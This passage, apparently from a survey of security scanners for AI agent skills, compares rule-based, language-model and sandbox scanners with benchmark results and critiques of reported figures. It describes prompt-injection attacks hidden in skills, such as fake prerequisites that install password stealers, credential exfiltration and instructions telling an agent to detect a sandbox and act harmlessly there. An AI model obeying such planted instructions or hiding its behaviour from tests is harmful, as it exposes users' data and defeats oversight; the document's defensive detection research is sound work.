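Those sets contain only skills with attacks in them, so the perfect score doesn't show how often the scanner raises false alarms. Mecca and colleagues tested this on 130 skills that another group had labelled normal, and the scanner flagged 45 of them (35%). Reviewers upheld 74 of its 87 individual findings as real weaknesses, such as careless handling of credentials, but saw no sign of deliberate malice in any of them. A developer repairing a skill would find most of these reports useful, but a marketplace that blocks only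 malicious skills would have to count all 45 flagged skills as false alarms.

The choice of model also affects the result. With the same prompts on the 165 Skill-Inject attacks, eight models found between 84% and 100%:

| Model | Attacks identified | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | $15.42 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 99.4% | $10.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.4% | $32.31 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.2% | $16.29 |
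| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.3% | $2.50 |
| Gemma 31B | 92.7% | $0.37 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 86.1% | $0.16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.6% | $1.83 |

The two lowest scores have different causes. DeepSeek V4 Flash failed to complete 26 scans, usually because it returned an empty or unusable answer, and these failures seem to account for nearly all of its misses. GPT-oss 120B flagged almost every skill but often pointed to the wrong text, and most of its 214 additional findings had no support in the skill. Mecca and colleagues also tried Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task because of its cybersecurity safeguards. They chose Sonnet 5 because of its score on these 165 attacks, so its result on the other 180 is a fairer test.

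Wu and colleagues got much weaker results from a single prompt. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the raw text of 906 skills, of which 404 were malicious. The model caught 69% of the malicious skills, with three false alarms among the 502 benign ones, for an F1 of 0.812. They then gave the same model a list of capabilities and data flows extracted from each skill, and added a rule that could overturn a benign verdict when this evidence was strong enough. This setup caught 93% of the malicious skills, with 11 false alarms and an F1 of 0.949. In one real skill, the model judged a disguised reverse shell to be safe, and only the rule caught it.

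The two studies' results probably differ largely because they tested different attacks. Wu and colleagues' single prompt detected 86% of the attacks they built with Skill-Inject's method but only 32% of 44 malicious skills from real registries. With the extra evidence, it still detected only 64% of the real ones. The studies also used different models and prompts, so the comparison between them is rough, but a very high score on inserted attacks is weak evidence that a scanner will detect real malware.

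Language models should have an advantage over rules when an attack is not in English, because most rules look for English phrases. One of Mecca and colleagues' generated attacks, written in Chinese, told the agent to send every user question to an outside address and called this audit compliance. Their scanner found it, along with 29 other attacks that contained characters outside the basic English set. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a text with a few such characters may still be in English, and there is no breakdown by language. Non-English attacks also appear in real skills. Wu and colleagues quote, in translation, a messaging skill that told the agent to use it for all user questions and secretly passed every interaction through a background script.

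### Separate questions and a panel of models

A language-model scanner can give the same skill different verdicts on different runs, as Yang, Ying and colleagues found. Hou and Yang (2026) note in *SkillSieve* that this happens even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. They also argue that a model giving one overall verdict can overlook a particular kind of threat, and that there is no independent sign of how uncertain the verdict is.

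SkillSieve deals with the first of these problems by splitting the judgment into four questions. Rules first filter out skills that look harmless. For each remaining skill, a model answers all four in parallel:

- Do the instructions match the stated purpose?
- Does that purpose justify the permissions the skill requests?
- Does the skill conceal anything or bypass safety checks?
- Do the scripts and commands match what SKILL.md says about them?

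Each prompt contains the full skill and the warnings from the rules, and each answer consists of a risk score from 0 to 1, a rating and supporting evidence. The scanner combines the scores as

R = 0.35 s₁ + 0.25 s₂ + 0.25 s₃ + 0.15 s₄,

in the order of the questions above. A skill with R of at least 0.4 goes to a panel of three models.

For the video skill, the scores might be 0.8 for purpose, 0.6 for permissions, 0.3 for concealment and 0.7 for consistency. This gives R = 0.61, enough to reach the panel. The fourth question is useful for fake prerequisites because it can detect a program that the instructions require but the folder does not contain. In Hou and Yang's example, a real skill called auto-updater-nlt3m scored 0.95 on that question. It told the agent to run outside programs although its own script folder was empty.

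No single question can send a skill to the panel, because even a score of 1 on the most heavily weighted question adds only 0.35 to the total. But a score of 0.4 on all four questions gives a weighted total of 0.4, which is enough. This helps explain the scanner's trouble with skills whose legitimate work looks dangerous. Cryptocurrency wallets and trading tools handle private keys and contact exchanges, so they raise some suspicion on several questions at once. Skills of this sort caused about a third of the false alarms at this stage. Hou and Yang suggest using the highest of the four scores instead of the sum. That should clear many legitimate wallets, and it would also let a high score on one question send a skill to the panel.

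To deal with uncertainty, the scanner uses a panel of three models from different companies, GLM-5.1, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, none of which answered the earlier questions. Each reads the skill and the evidence and votes independently. A unanimous vote is final. Otherwise, the models see one another's evidence and vote again. If at least two then vote malicious, the scanner accepts that verdict. If two vote safe and one votes malicious, it holds the skill back and sends it to a human reviewer. In Hou and Yang's test, this last rule held back grok-scraper, a malicious skill that a simple majority would have let through.

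Disagreement among the panel's three models is a useful warning. Their agreement is less reassuring than three independent votes would be, because all three receive the same text, and a prerequisite plausible enough to get past one may well get past the others.

### Following an attack across several files

*Elementary, My Dear Watson* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from attacks that no single file reveals. In its example, a skill is presented as a tool for diagnosing connection problems. SKILL.md contains instructions for the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files. A settings file contains an upload address and a command that copies the user's Amazon cloud credentials into the bundle. A script then uploads the bundle. Collecting and uploading diagnostic files is ordinary, so the theft becomes clear only when someone follows the credentials from one file to the next.

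The MalSkills scanner (unrelated to the MalSkillBench collection) works in three stages. It first extracts sensitive operations, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a request. Code analysis finds the explicit ones, and a language model looks for others in prose and unfamiliar code. The model is told to report evidence without giving a verdict.

In the second stage, the scanner links the operations in a dependency graph. The graph connects each operation to the file that contains it and to the things it acts on, such as a path or a web address. It also connects two operations when data from one appears in the other. In the diagnostic skill, these connections form a chain from the credentials file, through the bundle, to the upload.

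The scanner then searches the graph for known malicious patterns, and a language model interprets whatever the patterns do not cover. The model reads a compact summary of connected operations, so it doesn't have to find the connections itself.

Wang and colleagues tested MalSkills on 100 malicious and 100 benign skills from ClawHub. It caught 92 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged five benign ones, for an F1 of 0.93. They then removed one component at a time:

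| Version | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full scanner | 92 | 5 |
| Without code analysis in the first stage | 27 | 0 |
| Without the language model in the first stage | 91 | 5 |
| Without known patterns in the last stage | 92 | 5 |
| Without the language model in the last stage | 82 | 49 |

On this test set, almost all the operations the scanner found came from code analysis, and the language model was needed mainly to tell harmful combinations from harmless ones. The model might help more with finding operations in attacks written mostly in prose.

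The F1 score again varied with the model, from 0.76 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.93 with GPT-5.3-Codex. When Wang and colleagues ran the scanner on 150,108 skills from seven registries, it flagged 620. They reviewed a random 100 of those and confirmed 76 as malicious.

MalSkills mainly missed skills with few explicit operations, including social engineering written as documentation and instructions that sent users to outside downloads. This weakness matters for the video skill because the dependency graph, like a regular expression, has little to work with when SKILL.md asks for a download without printing the command. Many of the skills it wrongly flagged did contain explicit operations, such as installation steps or scheduled tasks. Wang and colleagues also warn that untrusted instructions in a skill can mislead a language model used as a detector.

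Instructions inside images are also difficult for scanners that analyse only text. Hou and Yang limit SkillSieve to text files. According to Mecca and colleagues, Snyk's scanner warns about any possible image-based prompt and leaves the user to decide whether the image is harmful. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tested whether agents would carry out the malicious behaviour in 36 compromised versions of multimodal skills, which combine text with other media, so its results measure the agents' resistance. None of the scanner evaluations described here gives a detection rate for instructions placed in images.

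### Picking passages out of long skills

A malicious instruction may take up two lines in a skill of several thousand words. A model that reads the whole skill can give those lines too little weight, and it needs more compute as the skill gets longer. Etteib and colleagues designed Locate-and-Judge to find the few passages most likely to influence an agent and send only those to the judge.

Their method uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. An injected instruction can work only if the agent's model attends to it, so they expect a malicious passage to be among those that draw the most attention, even when every other passage is also an instruction.

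The scanner first splits the skill into headings, paragraphs, list items and code blocks. A very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, then reads the whole skill with a prompt telling it to understand the operational instructions. The prompt also tells it not to judge whether the skill is malicious. For each token i in the skill, the scanner calculates an average,

Aᵢ = (1 / |L||H||Q|) × Σ aᵢ(l, h, q),

where aᵢ(l, h, q) is the attention that token i receives in layer l, from attention head h, at position q in the text after the skill. The sum runs over the model's last four layers, all its attention heads and all those later positions. Adding up Aᵢ over the tokens in a passage gives the passage's score. The scanner keeps the top five, and a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judges each with a little surrounding text. If any passage scores above a set threshold, the scanner flags the skill.

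In a laboratory test with 21 malicious skills, the inserted attack ranked first among the passages in only four skills, but it was in the top five in 18 and the top ten in 20. When the judge received only the top five passages, the scanner flagged 11 of the 21 skills, so the judge missed the attack in at least seven skills even though it had received the malicious passage. When the judge received every passage, the scanner flagged 10. The difference of one skill is far too small to show that selecting passages improves accuracy. Neither version raised any false alarms.

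Locate-and-Judge made a larger difference on real marketplaces. Etteib and colleagues used it to scan 134,934 skills for about $34, against an estimated $76 for having the same judge read each skill in full. Reviewers confirmed 131 malicious skills among those flagged. Locate-and-Judge had found 109 of them, and full reading had found 81. Of the 82 skills that disguised their purpose, Locate-and-Judge found 68 and full reading found 37. Nobody reviewed the skills that both methods passed, so these figures don't give true recall rates, but they support the idea that long, harmless text can hide a short attack from the judge.

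Full reading was better at catching encoded installation commands written on a single line. Such a command appeared in 13 of the 22 malicious skills that only Locate-and-Judge missed. Locate-and-Judge had not separated that line from the text around it, so it never scored the line on its own. Some fake prerequisites take this form. Etteib and colleagues suggest a second, full reading to catch them.

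The review also shows how often people disagree about what counts as malicious. Of the 359 flagged skills, 131 were malicious, 27 were clear false alarms, 80 were offensive security tools and 121 remained in dispute. The reported precision of 83% leaves out the last two groups, and counting them as false alarms would lower it to 36%. A tool for testing stolen passwords may be legitimate for a security team and dangerous for anyone else, and readers often cannot tell from the skill's text who will use it. A better judge would help with some of the disputed cases, but others need a policy on which tools a marketplace accepts.

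### Small models and trained classifiers

Smaller models are useful for organisations that cannot send private skills to a commercial model, and for checks that must run quickly each time an agent loads a skill. Ou and colleagues tested five small language models on three test sets. When asked directly for a verdict, the models rarely raised false alarms but often missed attacks. Extracting the skill's behaviours and purpose first improved F1 in all 15 combinations of model and test set, by between 9 and 74 percentage points. With its standard small model, the scanner reached an F1 of 0.905 on MalSkillBench and took about 27 seconds per skill.

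A trained classifier is an even smaller model that learns from labelled examples and returns a score with no written reasoning. Mecca and colleagues describe SkillScan, an earlier scanner that uses rules and small text classifiers to select suspicious skills for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to review. The whole system, not just the classifiers, reached an F1 of 84% on 200 skills, 63 of which were vulnerable.

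The main risk is that a classifier learns to recognise particular publishers instead of malicious behaviour. Hou and Yang trained one on features such as counts of network calls and encoded strings. Its F1 was 0.918 on an ordinary held-out sample but fell to 0.671 when they tested it only on skills by authors absent from the training data. Since a few accounts publish many nearly identical malicious skills, a random split can easily put copies of the same attack in both the training and the test data.

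*LatentTriad* (2026) tries to compare a skill's stated purpose with its actions using a small detector. A language model reads the user's task and the skill, and the detector examines the model's internal numerical state before the model writes or does anything. The detector extracts separate representations of the skill's stated purpose, its operations and the whole context, and measures how far the relationships among them depart from those in benign skills. A compact version takes a median of 259 to 284 milliseconds, which would fit within the one-second limit that Etteib and colleagues set for a check at loading time. However, the detector needs access to the model's internal state, which companies that offer models only through an API do not usually provide.

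## How does a behavioural scanner watch what a skill does?

A behavioural scanner runs a skill in isolation and judges it by its recorded actions. Some products use "behavioural" for analysis that doesn't run the code. Cisco's Skill Scanner does this, as does another Cisco product whose "behavioral code scanning" combines static analysis with a language model. Neither can show what a downloaded program does when it runs.

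Security researchers have long run suspicious software to study it, a practice they call detonation. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of how skills expose users to attack, gives two earlier examples. Hulk ran 48,332 browser extensions on web pages designed to trigger them. In 2020, SkillExplorer ran 30,801 voice-assistant skills by sending them invented requests, and compared the data they asked for with their declared policies. Agent skills are harder to test this way because many are mostly text, which does nothing until an agent reads it and decides to act on it.

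### From sandbox to verdict

The scanner first needs a sandbox, usually a container that it can discard after the run. Liu and colleagues gave each skill its own Linux container with 2 GB of memory and a 60-second time limit.

The scanner then plants fake credentials, such as access keys and private login keys that unlock nothing. A calculator skill doesn't need to open them. If they turn up in outgoing traffic, that is strong evidence of theft, and no real credentials have been lost.

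Next, the scanner has to trigger the skill. Liu and colleagues used each skill's documented entry points and had GPT-5.2 write typical, unusual and adversarial requests based on the skill's description. They ran each skill three to five times with different inputs.

Some skills also need something the sandbox lacks, such as a Gmail account or a Mac. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) supplies fake versions of the missing commands, which record how the skill tries to use them. If a run fails before it reaches the skill's main steps, a language model diagnoses the problem, repairs the set-up and tries again, so that the scanner doesn't mistake a crash for good behaviour.

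During the run, the scanner records the agent's log, which lists the tools it called, and system calls, which are the requests programs make to the operating system to open files, start other programs or connect to the network. *AgentSpy* (2026) shows why both records are useful with an example in which the agent's log contains one successful tool call, while the system calls show the same command opening a private login key and then connecting to an outside server.

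Encrypted traffic is another problem because the scanner can see where it goes but not what it contains. SandyClaw, a commercial sandbox for skills described in *Trust Me, Import This* (2026), decrypts this traffic inside the sandbox to look for stolen data.

Finally, the scanner compares the record with the skill's purpose. A few rules, such as AgentSpy's rule against opening private login keys, can apply to almost any task, but most actions have to be judged in context. The math-calculator skill's network connection was suspicious because, unlike a weather skill, a calculator doesn't need one.

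### The fake prerequisite in a sandbox

Suppose a scanner asks an agent to summarise a video with the video-summary skill, and the agent follows the instruction to install the "transcript helper". The two records might look like this:

| Event | Agent's log | System calls and network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| The agent downloads the helper | A download command | A connection to an address unrelated to YouTube |
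| The agent runs the helper | A command that succeeds | A new process |
| The helper collects passwords | Nothing | The process opens the fake browser passwords |
| The helper sends them away | Nothing | The process connects to another unknown address |
| The agent summarises the video | A transcript request and a summary | A connection to YouTube |

The scanner now has evidence about the password stealer itself, which was never in the skill's folder, so it no longer matters how plausible the prerequisite sounded.

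But the agent may refuse to install the helper, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in Trend Micro's test of a similar trick. A sandbox with such a careful model could record a clean run of a malicious skill, so a model that is easier to trick works better here. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) ran its skills with GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model by then, which may have been easier to trick but also worse at completing the steps. The study called a skill malicious only if the log contained a concrete harmful action attributable to the skill, so a refusal would have left the skill merely suspicious.

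If the agent asks the user to install the helper, the sandbox has no user to respond. The scanner needs a simulated user who agrees to such requests, or it has to treat the agent's message as evidence.

The helper may also fail to run. The ClawHavoc campaign delivered Windows and Mac programs, which would not normally run in a Linux container, and an attacker's server may be offline by the time of the test. Liu and colleagues recorded outgoing traffic but did not forward it, so their sandbox could capture an attempt to download a program but not the program's behaviour. The attempt might still be enough to flag the skill.

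Truong-Le and colleagues use a more cautious approach, in which the sandbox agent skips dangerous steps and records what the skill requested and why the agent refused. They do not count a refusal as proof that the attack would have worked, but if they can trace the request to a line in SKILL.md, they count that line as evidence of dangerous intent. This works for a fake prerequisite, but the scanner is again judging a written instruction, which the sandbox helped it find. Even with these restrictions, adding runtime evidence to a model's reading of the skill raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.85 in their test.

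### From 4,287 candidates to 157 confirmed skills

Liu and colleagues used static rules and a language model to select 4,287 suspicious skills (4.4%) from the 98,380 they had collected, and ran only those in a sandbox. The sandbox therefore could not catch malicious skills that the first step had missed.

Of the 4,287 candidates, 762 set off at least one runtime indicator:

- The skill sent the fake credentials to an outside address.
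- It contacted undocumented addresses or sent unexpected data.
- It decoded and ran hidden code.
- It made unexpected use of administrator rights.

Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 skills, comparing the logs and code with each skill's documentation. They confirmed 157 as malicious.

The runtime indicators alone were therefore correct about 21% of the time. Most of the other 605 skills were benign tools for testing security, managing passwords or diagnosing problems, and their ordinary work resembles an attack. Running a skill can show that it sent a password somewhere, but a reviewer still has to decide whether that was legitimate.

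Liu and colleagues report a precision of 99.6% for the whole pipeline in a test on 150 malicious and 150 benign skills. The way they chose the skills made a high score likely. The malicious ones came from the 157 they had already confirmed, all of which had shown malicious behaviour in the sandbox, so a detector that looks for such behaviour should find it again in most of them. The benign ones came from the 94,093 skills that had matched no static pattern, so the test left out the hard benign cases, such as the password managers among the 605.

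The reported numbers also don't fit together. The test averaged 0.6 false positives in each of five rounds, or three in total. Even if the pipeline caught all 150 malicious skills, its precision would be 150/153, or 98.0%. The published 99.6% may come from dividing 150 by 150.6, which compares the false positives from one round with the malicious skills from all five. Either figure is weak evidence of precision on a real marketplace. The registries' decision to remove all 157 skills is better support for the labels, although Liu and colleagues had supplied the evidence.

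The sandbox may also have missed far more malicious skills than it found. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, chosen at random, and judged most of them to be dormant malware. Another eight were attacks that store a payload in one session and run it in a later one. If those proportions hold for all the unconfirmed candidates, about 3,900 more skills were malicious, and the pipeline confirmed only about 4% of the malicious skills among its candidates.

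That estimate is very uncertain. The researchers labelled the dormant skills as malware without seeing them do anything harmful, which is the kind of judgment the sandbox was meant to check. The result also fits poorly with their finding that most of the 605 skills were benign tools. More than 300 benign tools would make up over 7% of the unconfirmed candidates, but such tools made up only about 5% of the sample the reviewers checked. The pipeline's recall was probably low, but these data can't show how low.

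### SkillDetonate: following marked data

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillDetonate, a scanner that tries to distinguish legitimate use of sensitive data from theft by recording where the data goes.

The scanner keeps a list of sensitive files, such as private login keys. When the agent or a program opens one, a virtual file system returns a marker such as #data1 instead of the contents. The scanner then follows the marked data as it moves:

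- **Files and processes.** The scanner records which process reads and writes each file. Once a process has read marked data, every file it writes afterwards counts as marked too, even if it has compressed or encrypted the contents.
- **Values inside a program.** A label stays with the value while the program changes it, so encoding a key just before sending it doesn't hide its origin.
- **The agent's context.** The agent reads only the marker, never a secret. If it later puts #data1 into a web request, the scanner can trace the request back to the sensitive file.

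This method is unusual because it follows data through the agent's context. A system-call monitor can record that the agent read a key and later sent a message, but it can't show whether the message was based on the key. The marker shows that connection. The rule for files is less precise, because if a process reads a key and then writes an unrelated log, the log still counts as marked.

The scanner applies two policies to this record. First, marked data must not reach an outside address that isn't on a trusted list. Second, after reading the skill, the agent may write only to approved folders and may not install, download or run a program from an untrusted source. Under the second policy, the scanner could flag the video skill's helper before it stole anything.

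Both policies depend on lists that someone has to maintain. The phone-call skill clawcall sends its key to the company that issued the key, so it would pass only if that company's address were on the trusted list. A legitimate skill that installs a little-known helper could also violate the second policy.

SkillDetonate also handles skills that write their own instructions. A skill might contain encoded text that a script decodes into a new instruction file during the run. The scanner gives any such file to the agent to carry out, as if it had been part of the original skill.

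Ji and colleagues tested the scanner on 150 constructed attacks, each in its original form and in several disguises, and on real malicious skills from MalSkillBench. The counts here are calculated from their published percentages:

| Test skills | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed attacks, original | 147 of 150 | 98.0% |
| Constructed attacks, reworded or rearranged | 145 of 150 | 96.7% |
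| Constructed attacks, packed to unpack during the run | 143 of 150 | 95.3% |
| Constructed attacks, disguised by another group's method | 134 of 150 | 89.3% |
| Real malicious skills, original | 545 of 622 | 87.6% |
| Benign skills, in three forms | 3 of 150 | 2.0% |

The advertised 97% is the average of the first three rows. Including the fourth lowers the average to 95%. The constructed test did not include social-engineering attacks, which Ji and colleagues considered out of scope, so neither figure measures how well the scanner handles them.

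The false-positive rate of 2% comes from only 50 benign skills, each tested in three forms. The scanner flagged one of the 50 in their original form, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The test on real malicious skills included no benign ones, so it could not measure false positives.

The advertised 87% is an average of the 87.6% recall on the original real skills and the results for two disguised versions. MalSkillBench contains 703 real malicious skills, but Ji and colleagues excluded 81 whose effects they couldn't reproduce in a single Linux sandbox, leaving 622. A marketplace can't exclude skills because they are hard to run, and if those 81 count as misses, recall on the original skills falls from 87.6% to 78%. Many of the 622 are also near copies of one another, so they represent far fewer distinct attacks.

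The result on real skills is nevertheless encouraging for fake prerequisites. 607 skills contain one, so even if all 81 excluded skills were among them, at least 526 of the remaining 622 do. SkillDetonate missed 77 of the original skills in total, so it flagged at least 85% of those with a fake prerequisite. It may often have done so because the download triggered its second policy, and the test doesn't show how many legitimate prerequisites it would flag for the same reason.

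When only the markers were removed, SkillDetonate still detected 96% of the constructed attacks in the first three forms, but its false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16%, so following the data mainly helped it recognise harmless skills. When only the step that passes new instructions to the agent was removed, detection of packed attacks fell from 95% to 30%.

In most misses on real skills, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out. Other missed skills needed a live server, an access key or an account that the sandbox lacked, and a few exceeded the 900-second limit. Ji and colleagues suggest training a special agent that follows every instruction in a skill, including those an ordinary agent would decline.

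### Choosing a test that brings out the attack

A generic request may never trigger the malicious part of a skill. Lan and Xiao describe a file organiser with a rule that selects all .json files and sends them "for review". The rule does nothing in an empty folder, but it becomes dangerous when the folder contains auth.json, a file of login details.

Runtime Skill Audit therefore designs a test for each skill. A language model reads the skill, identifies which tools and data the skill might misuse, and writes a plausible user request that would involve them. The scanner then creates the necessary files and fake credentials, runs the request in OpenClaw with only that skill enabled, and records the result. For the file organiser, it would plant an auth.json and prompt the agent to tidy the folder.

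On 50 malicious and 50 benign skills, the scanner caught 44 malicious ones (88%) and wrongly flagged four benign ones (8%). It also used lessons from earlier runs and general knowledge about attacks. Without that guidance, it caught 82% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 16% of the benign ones. With only 50 skills in each group, each changed verdict would move a rate by two percentage points.

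Some of the detections also came from the agent's refusals. The scanner calls a skill malicious if the agent carries out a harmful action ("harmful executed") or recognises one and refuses ("harmful blocked"). In Lan and Xiao's example, a skill called report-brief-sync is described as a tool for tidying reports. Its helper script searches the text for words such as "archive", reassembles the path to the agent's login file from fragments, and prepares to send the file to an outside server. The agent read the script, recognised the theft and refused to run it. The scanner correctly labelled the skill malicious, even though no data left the sandbox.

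This is a good outcome for a marketplace, but it is ambiguous evidence about behavioural analysis, because the scanner's information about the attack came from a model that had read the code. The 88% combines detections like this one with detections based on observed behaviour.

Lan and Xiao also had an attacker repeatedly rewrite 20 malicious skills. Two static scanners caught all 20 at first and none after one or two rounds, while Runtime Skill Audit still caught 19 or 20 in every round. But the attacker chose each new version by how well it evaded the static scanners, so the test doesn't show how Runtime Skill Audit would perform against an attacker trying to evade it.

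Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSentry*, add a control run. An agent may open a sensitive file or delete something even without the skill, and a scanner that runs the task only once could blame the skill for it. SkillSentry runs the same task with and without the skill, first in an ordinary environment and then in one with a decoy, such as a fake access key that the task doesn't require. This makes four runs for each test. An action counts against the skill only if:

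- it occurs only when the skill is enabled,
- it is completed and not merely attempted,
- something in the skill's files explains it, and
- the advertised task doesn't require it.

If a run doesn't reach the behaviour being tested, SkillSentry reports the test as unresolved, which is better than passing every run that shows nothing suspicious. A language model simulates the test environment. This makes decoys easy to create, but the results depend on how realistically the model responds.

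On MalSkillBench, SkillSentry caught 94.7% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the benign ones. One configuration of Skill Vetter, a scanner that only reads the skill, caught more (98.7%) with slightly more false alarms (3.9%), and had a higher F1 (97.4% against 96.4%). The control run seemed more useful on SkillTrustBench, where SkillSentry caught 96% of the malicious skills and flagged 4% of the benign ones. Three scanners that used a language model only to read the skills each caught about 97% of the malicious ones but flagged between 43% and 54% of the benign ones.

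### What a clean run cannot rule out

A behavioural scanner can miss any action that doesn't occur during the test. Liu and colleagues found a skill called Stealth Ops that downloaded its payload only outside working hours, and only on a machine with administrator access and a name suggesting it ran a live service. Two other skills did nothing until they received a codeword. A 60-second run in an ordinary container is unlikely to meet such conditions.

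A longer run helps with short delays but not with an attack that waits a week. Changing the clock, machine name and files would reveal some of the attacks that a longer run misses, and the scanner can search the skill's code for clues about what to change. SkillSentry adds decoys based on such clues, but it can only test for conditions that it notices.

Attackers can also write skills that check whether they are running in a sandbox. Ordinary malware does this by looking for signs of a test machine. Ji and colleagues point out that a skill can simply instruct the agent to work out whether it is in a sandbox, and to stop or behave harmlessly if it is. More realistic sandboxes make this evasion harder, but no number of test runs can rule it out.

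A clean result for a fake prerequisite can also go out of date, because the attacker can replace a harmless download with a password stealer after the test. A marketplace that rescans only edited skills would miss the replacement.

Testing more conditions takes more time and tokens. SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds and 14,100 tokens per skill. At that rate, one sandbox would need about 150 days and 1.2 billion tokens to check the 85,130 skills that Yang, Ying and colleagues collected from ClawHub. Fifty sandboxes could finish in three days, so a large marketplace could run every skill once. SkillSentry's four runs per test, repeated for several suspected behaviours, would take much longer. This is one reason to run only suspicious skills, as Liu and colleagues did, even though the sandbox then can't catch anything the first filter misses.

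Some attacks work during the run without making unusual system calls. One example is the email skill that secretly copied messages to an outsider, because the system calls for sending a message to two people look much like those for sending it to three. A scanner can catch this attack if it records the recipients in the agent's tool calls. So the agent's log sometimes contains evidence that the system calls lack, which is the reverse of AgentSpy's lesson.

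An attack that changes only the agent's answers is even harder to detect. Truong-Le and colleagues mention a skill that leads a coding agent to recommend a software package the attacker chose. In the sandbox, the agent writes a normal-looking recommendation, and the harm comes later, when a developer installs the package. A skill that biases financial advice or gives the agent a new goal might also produce only text during a test.

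Guo and colleagues allowed for this when they checked the attacks in MalSkillBench. For code injection and mixed attacks, they looked for the expected behaviour in the system calls. For prompt injection, they searched the agent's written output for telltale phrases and asked a language model whether the answer had changed as the attacker intended. SkillSentry's control runs could, in principle, provide a normal answer to compare against. But its verifier accepts only completed tool actions and changes in the environment as evidence, so a biased answer alone would not count as a violation.

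## How well do scanners detect social engineering written in plain language?

Nobody has tested scanners on a large set of skills chosen because they persuade an agent or its user. MalSkillBench provides the nearest evidence, with separate results for prompt injection. Three scanners that use a language model caught between 75% and 98% of its prompt injections, while Cisco's rules alone caught 19%. But most of those injections are meant to change the agent's role, goals or answers, and few include a request to install anything. The collection also contains hundreds of fake prerequisites from real attacks, nearly all from a few campaigns.

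### How MalSkillBench made and checked its attacks

MalSkillBench contains 703 real malicious skills from ClawHub, 27 from the test suites of existing scanners, and 3,214 that a language model wrote. Guo and colleagues generated the last group because the real skills were too similar to test a scanner broadly.

They divided the possible attacks into 108 combinations of attack type, harm and hiding place, and aimed for a similar number of skills in each. They generated the skills with a version of Qwen3.5-35B altered so that it no longer refused harmful requests. For each new skill, they gave the model a real benign skill to use as a disguise and two examples of known attacks. If the harm was something code can do, such as stealing credentials, the examples came from 3,026 malicious Python packages. If the target was the agent's reasoning, they came from 20,961 hostile prompts in four public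 collections, which include many jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules). The model also listed the effects each attack should have.

The coding agent OpenCode then ran the skill in a sandbox, given an ordinary request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. As described earlier, the checks relied mainly on system calls for code injection and mixed attacks, and on the agent's written output for prompt injection. GPT-5.4-mini judged from that output whether the agent had obeyed the attack, recognised and refused it, or behaved normally. A skill passed if the agent obeyed or refused. If it failed, the generator got an explanation and tried again, up to three times.

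Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. The pass rate was 94.5% for code injection, 91.9% for mixed attacks and 75.8% for prompt injection. Prompt injections were most reliable when they looked most like ordinary documentation. Their pass rate was 89.7% when the whole document served as a cover, 74.3% when the attack took up one to three sentences, and 62.5% when it sat in comments or invisible characters. Guo and colleagues suggest that a full disguise gives the hostile instruction a coherent setting, whereas a short insertion competes with the benign text around it.

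These checks are weaker for prompt injection than for code. Some of the prompt injections are in the collection because an agent noticed and refused them, and an attack that an agent notices is probably easier for a scanner to detect too. Guo and colleagues don't say how many were included for this reason.

Two of the tested scanners, Cisco's scanner and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, also use GPT-5.4-mini. The overlap is indirect because the checker read the agent's output, while the scanners read the skill. The checker could still have favoured attacks that the model detects easily. If so, the advantage was small, since a scanner using Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than both.

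Two researchers also reviewed 300 of the generated skills, 100 of each type, and agreed that every one was malicious and correctly labelled. The true error rate for prompt injections could still be as high as about 3%, because the researchers checked only 100 of them. They could also see the sandbox evidence, so they were confirming the labels rather than assigning them blind.

### Results for 12 scanner configurations

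Guo and colleagues tested the scanners on all 3,944 malicious skills and on 4,000 benign ones, which were the most downloaded skills on ClawHub. The false-positive rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Scanner | Method | Recall | Benign skills flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 937 | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with language model | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 1,465 | 36.6% |
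| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 620 | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 2,542 | 63.6% |
| LLM Guard | Small text classifiers and rules | 44.6% | 1,215 | 30.4% |
| Cisco, static | Rules | 35.6% | 384 | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Listed as rules | 28.7% | 82 | 2.1% |
| Sentry, static | Rules | 28.7% | 548 | 13.7% |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 | 0.1% |
| Panguard, static | Rules | 18.6% | 229 | 5.7% |
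| SkillScan (by Nathan Mitchem) | Rules | 14.5% | 244 | 6.1% |
| Skill Security Scan | Rules | 8.7% | 858 | 21.5% |

The three scanners with the highest recall use a language model. SkillScan-Security uses rules and has nearly as high a recall, but it flags almost two thirds of the benign skills. Skill Security Scan does worse than chance because it flags a larger share of the benign skills than of the malicious ones. Among the leading three, AI-Infra-Guard has the best balance if avoiding false alarms is a priority, although Sentry has a slightly higher F1 (88.6% against 85.6%).

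The false-positive rates are also somewhat uncertain. Guo and colleagues treated the 4,000 skills as benign because they were popular and had passed ClawHub's screening, but didn't review each one by hand, so some of the alarms may have been justified. They call the benign skills "matched", but the disguises for the generated attacks came from a different marketplace, SkillsMP. The test therefore doesn't show whether a scanner can tell a particular skill from the same skill with an attack added.

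### The best scanner did not collapse on prompt injection

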